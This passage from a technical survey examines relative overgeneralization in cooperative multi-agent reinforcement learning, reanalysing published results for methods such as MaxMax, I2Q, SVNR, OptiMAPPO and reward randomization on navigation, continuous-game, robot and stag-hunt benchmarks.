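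Episodes of 50 steps would explain the difference, and two other tasks support this explanation. In the cargo task, where the stated length is 50 steps, the stuck learners scored −300, as expected for staying outside. In the two-target task, I2Q with the original schedule averaged −56.0 with a confidence interval of ±40.8. Returns in a 25-step episode must lie between 0 and −87.5, and eight returns in that range with that average could not vary enough to produce that interval. Two runs at about −151 and six at about −24 would reproduce both published figures, and spending 50 steps away from both targets gives a return of −150.

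If that is right, the two failed runs did not settle at the safe target, since 50 steps there would bring a total penalty of only 125. The other learners' averages, from −24.3 for MaxMax to −40.3 for the ordinary independent learner, also suggest that most runs found the better target. Few learners seem to have settled at the safe target, although an overcautious team would naturally end up there.

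The explanation fails in the prey task. The larger circle makes staying outside worth −1.5 per step, or −37.5 over 25 steps and −75 over 50, but the stuck learners scored about −57. That is too low for 25 steps, even if the pair incurred the penalty every time, and too high for 50 steps spent outside. Adding the two agents' rewards would also double the score in the basic task, but it would give −600 in the cargo task. The discrepancy remains unresolved. It doesn't affect comparisons between learners on the same task, but a researcher who rebuilds the benchmark from its written description is unlikely to reproduce the published scores.

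### The default reward as a control

Zhu and colleagues also tested the methods with the particle environment's default rewards, which don't penalize arriving alone. In ordinary navigation, MaxMax learned slightly more slowly than the independent and hysteretic learners but reached a similar level of performance. The delay disappeared when MaxMax used the rewards it received instead of those its reward model predicted. These runs show that the baselines can learn to navigate, so a general inability to navigate does not explain their failures in the penalized version.

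The default reward is still only a partial control because it removes both the penalty and the need for joint arrival, so agents that never meet could easily score well. A proper control would keep the circle and set P to 0, so that entering alone earned the same as staying out.

In the default prey task, predators earn 10 when they collide with the prey and nothing otherwise. MaxMax outperformed every baseline there even without a penalty, so part of its lead in the penalized version may come from better learning about a fast target or a rare reward. It had no such lead in ordinary, unpenalized navigation, which makes the comparison between P = 0.2 and P = 0.5 more convincing.

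### Particle Gather: two agents per particle

*Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a related task in which no agent can reach the target without help. Two particles have to meet at a fixed landmark. Two agents control each particle, one moving it horizontally and the other vertically. All four agents receive 5 when both particles are at the landmark, −2 when only one is, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 25 steps.

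The penalty is 40% of the reward, almost the same ratio as in the harder navigation task, where it is at most 42% of the largest gain. Splitting control of each particle between two agents makes the trap harder to escape. For someone controlling a whole particle, going to the landmark is worthwhile if the other particle is there more than 2/9 of the time (about 22%). If the four agents steer independently, and a particle arrives only when both of its agents steer towards the landmark, each agent must do so more than 47% of the time for the other particle to be there often enough, since 0.47 squared is about 0.22.

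Sheng and colleagues divide relative overgeneralization into two parts. *Perceived relative overgeneralization* occurs in training, when an agent plans around partners who behave differently from the best possible partners. *Executed relative overgeneralization* occurs in play, when the team would do better if an agent knew what the others were about to do. The second definition is unusually broad, since one of their examples is ordinary miscoordination between two equally good joint actions.

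The proposed remedy, *negotiated reasoning*, has agents adjust tentative choices to one another before settling on a joint action. The algorithm, SVNR (Stein variational negotiated reasoning), starts with a set of possible joint actions. The agents have a fixed order, and each takes account of the tentative choices of those before it. Each agent moves its own part of each joint action in a direction that raises the estimated team value, while a second term in the update keeps the possibilities from all converging on one point too early. The process stops when no agent changes its part any further. Since many rounds would be slow, a neural network learns to produce the outcome in a single pass. Randomness is gradually reduced during training so that the agents commit to the best joint action.

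The comparison used five seeds and 5,000 episodes per run:

| Method | Score in Particle Gather |
|---|---|
| SVNR | 4.76 |
| MADDPG | 0.00 |
| PR2 | 0.00 |
| Multiagent soft Q-learning | −0.54 |
| Lenient deep learning | −0.75 |
| ROMMEO | −0.87 |

PR2 and ROMMEO also give agents models of how their partners will act. The scores are probably single-step rewards rather than returns, since the return for a full 25-step episode could be as high as 125. They are probably not averages over the episode either, since an average of 4.76 would require the particles to reach the landmark after about one step.

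Only MADDPG and PR2 clearly ended at the safe equilibrium, where the particles stay away and the team earns 0. The other three baselines scored well above −2, the reward for a lone arrival, although Sheng and colleagues describe them as reaching the worst solution. The particles in these three baselines apparently still arrived alone some of the time. An overly cautious team would have stopped doing that, so unfinished learning or leftover randomness may explain these results better. The experiment had no zero-penalty control, so it is unclear whether the baselines could coordinate the two axes of movement even without the penalty.

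SVNR also gives its agents information that fully separate agents lack. During play, each agent uses its own random numbers and those drawn by the agents before it in the order. When Sheng and colleagues removed this shared information, performance in Particle Gather fell. Giving every agent the random numbers of all the others worked about as well as the ordered version.

The proof that SVNR avoids relative overgeneralization covers an idealized version of the method, with a finite set of actions, correct value estimates and enough rounds of negotiation for the agents to agree. The version used in the experiments has continuous actions and replaces the rounds with a trained network, so its success in Particle Gather is an empirical result that the proof does not guarantee. The researchers expect the method to scale poorly, because at least one agent has to reason about all the others.

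Later versions of this work add little evidence about Particle Gather itself. *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), an extended abstract, repeats the 2023 scores. The 2026 paper of the same title (Sheng, Wang and colleagues) reports that SVNR also outperformed other methods on simulated robots. An online summary of *Negotiated Reasoning* lists MaxMax among the 2026 baselines but gives its scores only for the robots. MaxMax's score on a half-cheetah, −134 ± 16, matches the one Zhu and colleagues obtained with their own penalized reward. SVNR scored 8,853, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same task. It would be more useful to compare them directly on navigation with a solo penalty, preferably with both given access to the same information and with P set to 0, 0.2 and 0.5.

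## Continuous games and simulated robots with several controllers

The continuous tasks in this section place an unrewarding region between the safe outcome and the coordinated optimum, which is a valley, a belt of zero reward or a band of bad speeds, depending on the task. Unlike the navigation tasks, which explicitly penalize an agent for arriving alone, they have no rule against acting alone. A single agent controlling every action might get stuck too, and if it would, a team's failure is poor evidence of a coordination problem.

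### Two hills of different widths

Wei and colleagues used a game called Max of Two Quadratics, which Panait and colleagues had studied in 2006. Two agents each choose one number between −10 and 10, and both receive the larger of two values. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives them as:

f₁ = −0.8 [((a₁ + 5)/3)² + ((a₂ + 5)/3)²]

f₂ = 10 − (a₁ − 5)² − (a₂ − 5)²

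The first formula describes a broad, low hill that peaks at 0 when both agents choose −5, and the second a narrow, high hill that peaks at 10 when both choose 5. An agent that moves three units from the top of the broad hill costs the team 0.8, while the same move from the top of the narrow hill costs 9. (The constants printed in Wei and colleagues' paper place both hills at the same point, which must be a slip, since their text puts the worse solution at −5 for both agents.)

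A policy-gradient learner doesn't compare the two peaks. It follows the slope at its current action. If the pair is on the broad hill, raising a₁ slightly changes the reward at a rate of −0.18(a₁ + 5), and on the narrow hill at a rate of 2(5 − a₁). Suppose a share q of the partner's actions put the pair on the narrow hill. Averaged over the partner's actions, agent 1's slope is then

2q(5 − a₁) − 0.18(1 − q)(a₁ + 5).

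When a₁ = 1, the pair is on the narrow hill if the partner chooses a number between about 3.2 and 8.7. The agent moves towards that hill only if the probability of such a choice, q, exceeds 12%. If the partner's choices are normally distributed around 0, this requires a standard deviation of more than about 2.7. With less exploration, both agents drift down to −5.

This is the averaging problem that Wei and colleagues describe, but averaging explains only part of the trap. An agent that plays anything below about 0.28 is on the broad hill whatever its partner does. The slope at 0 points towards −5 even if the partner already plays 5. If an agent assumed the best possible reply to each of its actions, its reward would still fall as it moved from 0 to 1.3 before rising.

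The starting point therefore matters a great deal. Wei and colleagues write that the gradient points to the worse solution over almost all of the joint-action space, but the share is about 79%. If MADDPG had started at random points in that space, about 10 of its 50 runs would have begun on the narrow hill. None of the 50 runs ended there, which suggests that the policies started near the middle of the range, as new neural networks usually do. Completely random play creates the trap in a payoff table, but here it would favour the better hill, because against a uniformly random partner choosing 5 earns −3.9 on average and choosing −5 earns −5.2.

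A single controller that chose both numbers and followed the gradient from (0, 0) would also end at (−5, −5). MADDPG's failure is therefore partly an ordinary failure of local search.

### Searching the whole square

Wei and colleagues propose multiagent soft Q-learning, which searches more widely. Each agent learns a policy over joint actions and then performs only its own part. The policy chooses each joint action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's estimated value and α is a temperature. A high temperature spreads the choices over the square, and a low one concentrates them on the joint actions with the highest estimated value.

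The experiment multiplied all rewards by 0.1 and lowered α from 1 to 0.001 late in training. If the learned values were accurate, the better hill would hold roughly 30% of the probability at α = 1, because it is narrow, and more than half once α fell below about 0.5. The method ended on this hill in 72% of the 50 runs. Because the method searches joint actions, its success doesn't show whether the obstacle was coordination or local search.

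Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only on a game with a single state, and that the space of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. The 2019 paper on recursive reasoning proposes that each agent model how its partner would respond to its action, and argues that this removes the need to tune the cooling schedule.

Sheng and colleagues extended the game to three agents and varied the width of the better hill. The tops of the hills are still worth 10 and 0:

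| Method | Width 3 | Width 2 | Width 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVNR | 9.60 | 9.64 | 9.71 |
| Lenient deep learning | 9.54 | 1.63 | −0.07 |
| Multiagent soft Q-learning | 8.92 | −0.58 | −0.34 |
| ROMMEO | 6.14 | 1.59 | −0.59 |
| PR2 (recursive reasoning) | 4.76 | −0.64 | −0.29 |
| MADDPG | 2.08 | −0.66 | −0.64 |

Their paper says in one place that a wider hill makes the failure more likely and in another that a narrower one does. In the results, every method except SVNR does worse with a narrower hill. At a width of 3, lenient learning does about as well as SVNR, so this width hardly distinguishes between the better methods.

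However, the hill's width controls coordination difficulty less precisely than a solo penalty does. In three dimensions, halving the width can shrink the hill to an eighth of its volume. The agents then find it less often and must match one another more closely, but a single controller would also have more trouble finding it. The baselines fail on a small target, but their scores don't measure how much of the failure comes from dividing the decision among three agents.

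### The differential game

Zhu and colleagues use a game of many steps, adapted from earlier work on I2Q, in which agents move along a line from −1 to 1. On each step, every agent picks a number between −1 and 1 and moves by a tenth of it. The shared reward depends on how far the agents are from the centre as a group:

l = √((2/N) Σ xᵢ²)

Here N is the number of agents and xᵢ is agent i's position. With two agents, l is the distance from the centre of a square whose axes are the two positions. The reward per step is:

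| Distance l | Reward | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to m | 0.5 (cos(πl/m) + 1) | 1 |
| From m to 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.6 to 1 | 0.15 (cos(5π(l − 0.8)) + 1) | 0.3 |
| Above 1 | 0 | 0 |

An episode lasts 25 steps and starts from random positions. With two agents, m is 0.13. The central peak then covers 1.3% of the square, the ring that gives rewards of up to 0.3 covers 50%, and a band of zero reward separates them.

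Two agents that each stand 0.57 from the centre are on the ring and earn 0.3 per step. If one moves to the centre alone, l falls to 0.57 and the team earns nothing. If both move, it earns 1. This is a coordination problem without any negative reward. In the tipping-point formula for payoff tables, R is 1, S is 0.3 and P is 0, so moving to the centre gives a higher expected reward if the partner is there more than 23% of the time, but a partner at a random position is close enough to the centre only 13% of the time.

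Zhu and colleagues set m = 0.13(N − 1), so the peak widens as agents join. This changes the difficulty in a way that the number of agents alone does not reveal:

| Agents | m | Joint positions inside the peak | The same if m stayed at 0.13 | Partners' positions that let one agent complete the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.7% | 0.21% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 2.9% | 0.035% | 9% |
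| 5 | 0.52 | 6.2% | 0.006% | 14% |

The last column gives the share of the partners' possible positions from which one agent could bring the team inside the peak by moving to the centre. By this measure, the five-agent game is about as hard as the two-agent game. Without the adjustment, a random start with five agents would fall inside the peak about once in 17,000 episodes, and sparse reward would become the main difficulty. But the adjustment also narrows the belt of zero reward from 0.47 to 0.08, and with six agents the peak would reach the ring.

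Zhu and colleagues trained each method with eight seeds. The average returns, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Learner | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMax | 19.6 ± 0.2 | 19.5 ± 0.2 | 20.1 ± 0.1 | 20.4 ± 0.1 |
| Hysteretic | 19.5 ± 0.2 | 16.2 ± 4.1 | 12.8 ± 4.6 | 16.0 ± 4.0 |
| Independent | 14.7 ± 4.6 | 15.5 ± 3.8 | 14.1 ± 4.2 | 13.9 ± 4.3 |
| I2Q, original schedule | 17.8 ± 3.0 | 16.0 ± 3.8 | 16.3 ± 4.3 | 16.9 ± 3.3 |
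| I2Q, new schedule | 14.6 ± 4.2 | 8.2 ± 3.9 | 12.6 ± 4.5 | 3.0 ± 0.7 |

A team needs about six or seven steps to reach the centre, so a return of 19 or 20 is close to perfect. A team that stays on the ring can earn at most 7.5. The averages and intervals for two agents are consistent with each run scoring either about 19 or about 7. If so, the independent learner succeeded in five of eight runs, the hysteretic learner in all eight, and I2Q with its original schedule in seven.

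The hysteretic learner's results for three, four and five agents are consistent with six, four and six successes in eight seeds. This roughly matches the last column of the previous table, where three and four agents are harder than two and five, but eight seeds are too few to confirm the pattern. Zhu and colleagues write that the baselines get slightly worse as agents are added, but the independent learner barely changed. MaxMax's score rose a little, probably because a wider peak starts giving reward earlier.

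With five agents and the new schedule, I2Q averaged 3.0, well below the reward for the ring. Those runs evidently failed to learn even the safe outcome, so relative overgeneralization does not explain their failure.

### Noise and shifted rewards

Zhu and colleagues also tested the two-agent game with random noise, adding it to each agent's position on every step in one pair of experiments (standard deviation 0.02 or 0.05) and to the reward in another (standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1). MaxMax performed best when positions were noisy. When rewards were noisy, it found the optimum with every seed, while the baselines got worse.

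The noisy rewards are a mild test of an optimistic learner. The peak's reward is 0.7 higher than the ring's, so noise would have to raise a reward on the ring by seven standard deviations to match it. The noisy climbing games are much harder because their poorer joint actions often give a higher reward than the optimum by chance. MaxMax's reward model also filters out much of this noise.

Noise in the positions changes the game more. At a standard deviation of 0.05, two agents that steer back to the centre on every step would still miss it by enough to cut their average reward from 1 to about 0.54. The ring is wider, so the average reward there would still be about 0.26. The noise therefore makes the transitions unpredictable and also reduces the advantage of coordinating. The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that I2Q assumes a deterministic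 environment when it learns its ideal next states, and that obtaining them in a stochastic environment is an open problem.

Zhu and colleagues found that a simpler change, subtracting a constant from every reward during training, had a large effect. In the runs they plotted, the constant was 2. This lowers every policy's return over 25 steps by the same 50 points, so the best policy stays the same. But after the shift all true values are well below zero, while an untrained neural network's estimates start near zero. Actions the agent has rarely tried keep their high initial estimates and look better than familiar ones, so the agent explores them.

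With the original rewards, by contrast, all true values are zero or higher, and agents collect most of their early rewards on the ring, so the estimates there rise first. During the first 16 updates, estimates were lower at the centre than at the edges with the original rewards, and higher at the centre with the shifted ones. Shifting the rewards significantly improved MaxMax with both two and four agents.

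Zhu and colleagues describe reward shifting as part of MaxMax's implementation. If the baselines learned from unshifted rewards, some of MaxMax's lead in this game may come from the shift rather than from its search over next states. MaxMax beat the baselines here even when it sampled only one alternative next state, which suggests the shift may have helped. A fair comparison would apply the same shift to every learner. This question matters less in their navigation tasks, where all rewards are already zero or negative.

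Shifting the rewards can also cause problems if an episode can end early, as when a walking robot falls over, because subtracting a constant from every step's reward encourages the agent to end the episode.

### Several agents in one body

Multi-Agent MuJoCo takes robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo and divides control of each robot's joints among several agents. Peng and colleagues released it with a learning method called FACMAC. A label such as "2×3" means two agents with three joints each. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which each agent observes the part of the body around its own joints and all agents share a reward for the robot's overall performance. *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (2026) still uses the benchmark as one of its two test suites.

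Researchers often justify the benchmark by pointing out that the agents share one body. *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (2026) notes that one agent's mistake can make the whole robot lose its balance or fall. This gives agents a reason to coordinate, but it doesn't by itself create a safe equilibrium that draws them away from a better outcome. In the ordinary tasks, the reward mostly grows with forward speed, so a small improvement by one limb usually increases the reward slightly.

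Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the reward for the half-cheetah, a flat, two-legged runner with six joints. Two agents control three joints each. On every step, the team receives:

- −7 if the speed is below 0.7
- −9 if it is between 0.7 and 0.8
- −2 if it is above 0.8

Over a 25-step episode, a robot that always moves slowly scores −175, and one that always moves fast would score −50. The robot needs a few steps to get up to speed, so the best achievable score is slightly below −50.

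| Learner | Average return | Fast steps out of 25, at least |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMax | −134 ± 16 | 8.2 |
| I2Q, original schedule | −136 ± 5 | 7.9 |
| I2Q, new schedule | −141 ± 9 | 6.8 |
| Hysteretic | −153 ± 10 | 4.5 |
| Independent | −164 ± 10 | 2.2 |

The last column assumes that the robot spent no time in the penalized band. MaxMax did best but closed only about a third of the gap between always moving slowly and always moving fast, leaving the task mostly unsolved. Its lead over I2Q is far too small to rank the two.

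This reading depends on the episode length. Zhu and colleagues say that episodes in this task last 25 steps, and the scores in the differential game match that length, but their scores in several navigation tasks fit 50 steps better. Over 50 steps, −134 would mean about 43 fast steps and −164 about 37, so even the independent learner would have run fast most of the time. The published averages show either that no method got far, if episodes lasted 25 steps, or that none fell into the trap, if they lasted 50.

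Zhu and colleagues used the same reward for the half-cheetah with a 4–2 split of the joints and for the ant, a four-legged robot, with two and four agents. MaxMax was slightly ahead each time. They attribute I2Q's good results to the mild relative overgeneralization in these tasks, which they kept mild because the robots are already hard to control. I2Q may instead have done well because the banded reward tests something other than relative overgeneralization.

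### Would a single controller get stuck too?

The extra penalty of 2 depends on the speed of the whole body, so a single controller of all six joints would face the same rewards. That controller would also have to accelerate through the band, or skip over it between steps, to reach the better reward.

Each step in the band earns 2 less reward than a slow step, while each fast step earns 5 more, so one fast step more than makes up for two steps in the band. A learner that looks ahead should accept the loss and pass through. One that improves its policy by small changes might not, depending on how much its speed varies.

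Suppose the speed at each step follows a bell curve around 0. A slight increase in the average moves some steps into the band and others above it. The expected reward rises if the curve is at least 2/7 as high at 0.8 as it is at 0.7, which happens when the standard deviation is more than about 0.25. Below that, small increases in average speed lower the expected reward, so training favors staying slow. The number of controllers does not affect this calculation.

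The band could still create a coordination problem if one leg working alone could only bring the robot to a speed between 0.7 and 0.8, and both legs together could push it beyond 0.8. The reward would then be −9 if one leg worked, −2 if both did and −7 if neither did. Working would give a leg a higher expected reward than not working if its partner worked more than 22% of the time. But the reward doesn't ensure that one leg alone produces a speed in such a narrow range.

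A control experiment could test whether the team's slowness is a coordination failure. Researchers would train one controller for all six joints and a team of two, each with the band at −9 and again at −7, the value for slow movement, using the same learning method and number of steps. If only the team with the band at −9 stayed slow, that would be good evidence of a coordination failure. If the single controller also stayed slow at −9 but not at −7, the band would be an ordinary local optimum. If both the single controller and the team stayed slow at −7 as well, the robot would be hard to control.

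The team should also run the task once with both agents observing the whole body. In the published task, each agent observes only its own part, so splitting the robot reduces each agent's information as well as its control.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) treats speed as a safety issue, using Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks in which the agents incur a cost whenever their robot exceeds a speed limit. Slowing down is the correct response in these tasks, and going even faster would not lead to a better outcome. The paper's method, which trains on episodes simulated by a learned model, earned 2.8 to 12 times the reward of two other constrained methods, and all three stayed within the limit. The paper also reports some evidence that agents earn less when they act without messages from their teammates, which is another reason to separate the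 effects of control and information.

### Optimistic policy gradients

Researchers have also used the ordinary robot rewards to test methods against relative overgeneralization. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient for Cooperative Tasks*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) modified MAPPO, a policy-gradient method with a central critic, to create OptiMAPPO. MAPPO calculates an *advantage* for each action, which measures how much better the result was than expected. It makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. OptiMAPPO multiplies every negative advantage by a number η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 it is ordinary MAPPO, and at η = 0, the setting in most of the experiments, it ignores results that were worse than expected.

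The climbing game shows why this helps. Suppose two agents have settled on joint B and expect a reward of 7. If one tries A alone, the team loses 30, and MAPPO makes A less likely. OptiMAPPO ignores that result. Only joint A, with a reward of 11, beats the expected 7, so whenever both agents happen to try A, they become more likely to repeat it. OptiMAPPO reached the maximum return of 275 in this game, while MAPPO reached 175. It also reached the maximum of 250 in the penalty game at every penalty up to 100. The same rule would reinforce lucky results and ignore unlucky ones, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that misleading random rewards could lead OptiMAPPO to a poor solution.

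They then tested the method on 11 unmodified Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each. OptiMAPPO learned more slowly at first because it discards the information in bad results, but it ended with clearly higher returns than MAPPO and two related methods on most tasks. On a task where 17 agents had to make a humanoid robot stand up, the baselines' returns fluctuated during training, while OptiMAPPO's rose more steadily. On a half-cheetah with six agents, returns improved gradually as η fell.

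Zhao and colleagues attribute these gains to less relative overgeneralization, although they concede that it may not be severe in the robot tasks. None of the tasks has a known safe equilibrium or a penalty that an experimenter could remove. The gains could also have a single-agent explanation. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on PPO, the single-agent method behind MAPPO, in which clipping or reversing negative advantages kept the policy from losing its randomness too early and led to better final policies. If OptiMAPPO's rule helps a single controller just as much, its success on the robots is weak evidence that it improves coordination. Running ordinary and optimistic PPO with one controller for the whole robot would test this.

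Their comparison with FACMAC gives some indirect evidence, because it covers three ways of dividing each robot. The table shows average returns and standard deviations:

| Robot and division | FACMAC | OptiMAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | 308 ± 78 | 6,104 ± 181 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 1,922 ± 286 | 6,308 ± 115 |
| Ant, 8 agents | 1,953 ± 2,276 | 6,393 ± 59 |
| Walker, 2 agents | 713 ± 600 | 4,571 ± 262 |
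| Walker, 3 agents | 1,082 ± 572 | 4,583 ± 143 |
| Walker, 6 agents | 950 ± 542 | 4,957 ± 651 |
| Half-cheetah, 2 agents | 5,069 ± 2,791 | 6,500 ± 574 |
| Half-cheetah, 3 agents | 5,379 ± 4,229 | 6,888 ± 407 |
| Half-cheetah, 6 agents | 3,483 ± 3,374 | 6,983 ± 490 |

Zhao and colleagues present FACMAC as a competing optimistic method because it evaluates each agent's action against its partners' newest policies. OptiMAPPO performs far better than FACMAC on the ant and the walker, but the two methods differ in much more than how they are optimistic, so the runs that vary only η are better evidence for OptiMAPPO's form of optimism.

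Comparing returns as a robot is divided among more agents is more informative. If sharing a body created a serious coordination trap, returns should fall as more agents share it. OptiMAPPO's average returns instead rise slightly on all three robots, though most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. FACMAC's averages show no steady decline either, which makes it less likely that OptiMAPPO is overcoming a trap that grows with the number of agents.

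### When dividing the robot helps

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a single controller with a team, using versions of the ant, half-cheetah and humanoid from a faster simulator. The robot had to reach a random point within 10 metres, and a step counted as a success if the robot's centre of mass was within half a metre of the target. In one setup a single policy controlled all the joints, and in the other a separate agent controlled each limb. Both used contrastive learning, which trains an agent to recognize which actions tend to lead to which later positions.

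The team learned faster on two of the three tasks and also reached a higher final success rate on one of them. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that dividing the robot makes the search easier, since each agent considers only the joints in its own limb. The agents also shared one neural network, so each step of the robot gave it several training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

IPPO, an independent policy-gradient method, made no progress on these tasks. It received a reward only at the target, and Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that this sparse reward made exploration too difficult. Its failure is therefore not evidence of relative overgeneralization, especially since the contrastive learners succeeded with the joints divided in the same way.

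The experiment included no penalty for partial effort, so it can't show how a team and a single controller would compare on the banded half-cheetah. But it weakens the assumption that dividing a robot among several controllers automatically makes the problem harder. The single-controller run also matters more for the banded reward as a result, because a team might outperform a single controller there too.

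Half-cheetah scores are hard to interpret unless the reward function is reported with them. Returns under the banded reward cannot exceed zero, so SVNR's score of 8,853 must come from a different reward function than MaxMax's −134.

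## Stag hunts with separate rewards

In nearly all the tasks described so far, the agents share one reward, so an agent that stays back still loses when its partner attempts the coordinated action alone. In a *stag hunt*, each agent receives its own reward and can avoid that loss by choosing the safe action. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters tracking a stag when a hare appears. Each must decide whether to keep hunting the stag or chase the hare.

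Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied a version with two actions, hunting and foraging. Each agent earns 2 if both hunt, and a forager always earns 1. They varied the payoff for hunting alone. With a solo penalty of 2, the payoffs to agents 1 and 2 are:

| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
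| **Agent 1 forages** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Joint hunting and joint foraging are both equilibria. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria, *payoff dominance* and *risk dominance*. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent a higher reward than the alternative, as joint hunting does here. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher average reward against a partner equally likely to choose either action. Hunting averages 0 against such a partner and foraging gets 1, so joint foraging is risk-dominant. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that large evolving populations tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when the other one gives higher rewards.

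Let R be the payoff for joint hunting, S the safe payoff and P the solo penalty. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting earns pR − (1 − p)P on average and foraging earns S, so hunting is better when

p > (S + P)/(R + P).

For the table above, that is 75%. Foraging is risk-dominant whenever this tipping point exceeds one half, which happens when P > R − 2S. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper has the inequality the wrong way round.) The next table compares it with the shared-reward formula from the payoff tables, using R = 2 and S = 1 for both:

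| Solo penalty P | Tipping point, separate rewards | Tipping point, shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 43% |
| 10 | 92% | 48% |
| 100 | 99% | 49.8% |

With separate rewards, a larger penalty makes only hunting riskier, and the tipping point approaches 100%.

A large enough penalty can therefore make foraging the right choice even with a well-trained partner. Suppose P is 100 and the partner has learned to hunt but still acts at random on 5% of steps, so it forages by accident 2.5% of the time. Hunting with it then earns −0.55 on average, compared with 1 for foraging. If the reward were shared, hunting would still earn −0.55, but foraging would earn about −97. So a pair of agents that ends up foraging in a stag hunt may have responded sensibly to the risk rather than fallen into relative overgeneralization.

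### Agents that value a partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer tried to make joint hunting more likely by changing the reward each agent learns from. A *prosocial* agent learns from (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's, so it is selfish at α = 0 and weights both rewards equally at α = 0.5. In the basic stag hunt, this multiplies the agent's tipping point by 1 − α. An agent with α = 0.5 therefore has a tipping point below one half however large the penalty, and two such agents in effect play for a shared reward.

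They proved that joint hunting becomes easier to reach as either agent's α rises, and that if one agent's α is high enough, the pair will always end up hunting together. In the basic stag hunt, this guarantee requires α = 1, meaning that the agent ignores its own reward completely, so it does not cover the value of 0.5 that they tested. Setting α to 0.5 still helped, but it did not ensure success. One prosocial agent in a pair worked almost as well as two.

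The results were less encouraging in groups of five. Making one agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted if that agent was at the center and the other four played only with it, but had little influence when all five played with one another. In a *weak-link game*, each agent chose an effort from 0 to 5 and earned A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Coordination stayed poor even with five prosocial agents and a high A. If the other four choose at random, raising one's effort from 2 to 3 has only a 1 in 16 chance of raising the group's minimum, so a selfish agent benefits on average only if A exceeds 16. For an agent that gives half the weight to the group's average reward, A must still exceed 9.6.

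Peysakhovich and Lerer also built small gridworlds. In their Markov Stag Hunt, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid collect plants worth 1 point each, while a stag moves towards the closer agent. The agents earn 5 points each if they step on the stag together, but an agent that steps on it alone receives a penalty. In Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2 points.

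One prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. The agent the stag is chasing tends to run into it while its partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. Two prosocial agents did better. In a variant where the stag fled, agents never learned to hunt, even at fairly large penalties, because they almost never landed on it at the same moment, a failure that has more to do with sparse reward than with risk.

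### Training on randomized rewards

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses a harsher stag hunt. Each agent earns 4 if both hunt and 1 if both forage. If only one hunts, the forager earns 3 and the hunter's payoff ranges from −5 down to −100. Hunting is the better choice only if the partner's chance of hunting is above a tipping point, which rises from 86% to 99% as the lone hunter's payoff falls. The forager's bonus when its partner hunts makes hunting harder to justify, and *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) includes the same kind of bonus.

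Tang and colleagues proved an upper limit on how often policy gradients find joint hunting when each agent's initial probability of hunting is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At least one agent has to start above the tipping point, which happens at most 27% of the time when the lone hunter gets −5 and 2% of the time when it gets −100. If the agents follow the exact gradient, the chances are only about 4% and 0.02%, because the average of their two starting probabilities has to be above the tipping point. Neural networks usually start with a hunting probability near 50%, well below the tipping point. In ten seeds per setting with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, agents rarely learned to hunt together, and did so less often as the penalty for hunting alone grew.

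Tang and colleagues' remedy, *reward randomization*, trains a separate pair of agents on each of many copies of the game with random payoffs, then keeps the pair that does best under the original payoffs. For two-action games with payoffs drawn between −1 and 1, they proved that the chance that none of N pairs learns to hunt together is at most 0.6ᴺ, or 0.6% for ten pairs. The size of the original penalty doesn't matter because the agents don't train on it at this stage. The chosen pair may then train further on the original game, a step called fine-tuning.

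#### Monster-Hunt

Tang and colleagues adapted the Markov Stag Hunt into Monster-Hunt. An agent gains 2 for an apple and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone, while catching the monster together earns each agent 5. An agent choosing between an apple and the monster should expect a higher reward from the monster only if its partner is more than 57% likely to join it. A partner moving at random over the 25 cells would be in the monster's cell about 4% of the time.

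| Rewards used in training | Score under the original rewards |
|---|---|
| Original | 76 |
| Original, shared between the agents | 113 |
| Joint catch 5, apple 1, lone meeting −5 | 112 |
| Joint catch 5, apple 0, lone meeting +5 | 218 |
| Randomized, then fine-tuned | 258 |

These scores are probably the sum of the two agents' rewards, since a joint catch on every step of a 50-step episode would earn each agent only 250.

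Ordinary policy gradients failed to discover joint hunting. Sharing the reward helped, but left the agents far from the best strategy. Under some of the randomized rewards, the agents learned to stand together in one cell and wait for the monster. Under others, they occasionally learned a better strategy, which was to meet first and then chase the monster side by side. After fine-tuning, the agents always ended up with this better strategy. The original penalty no longer drove them apart, presumably because each agent's partner was now almost always beside it.

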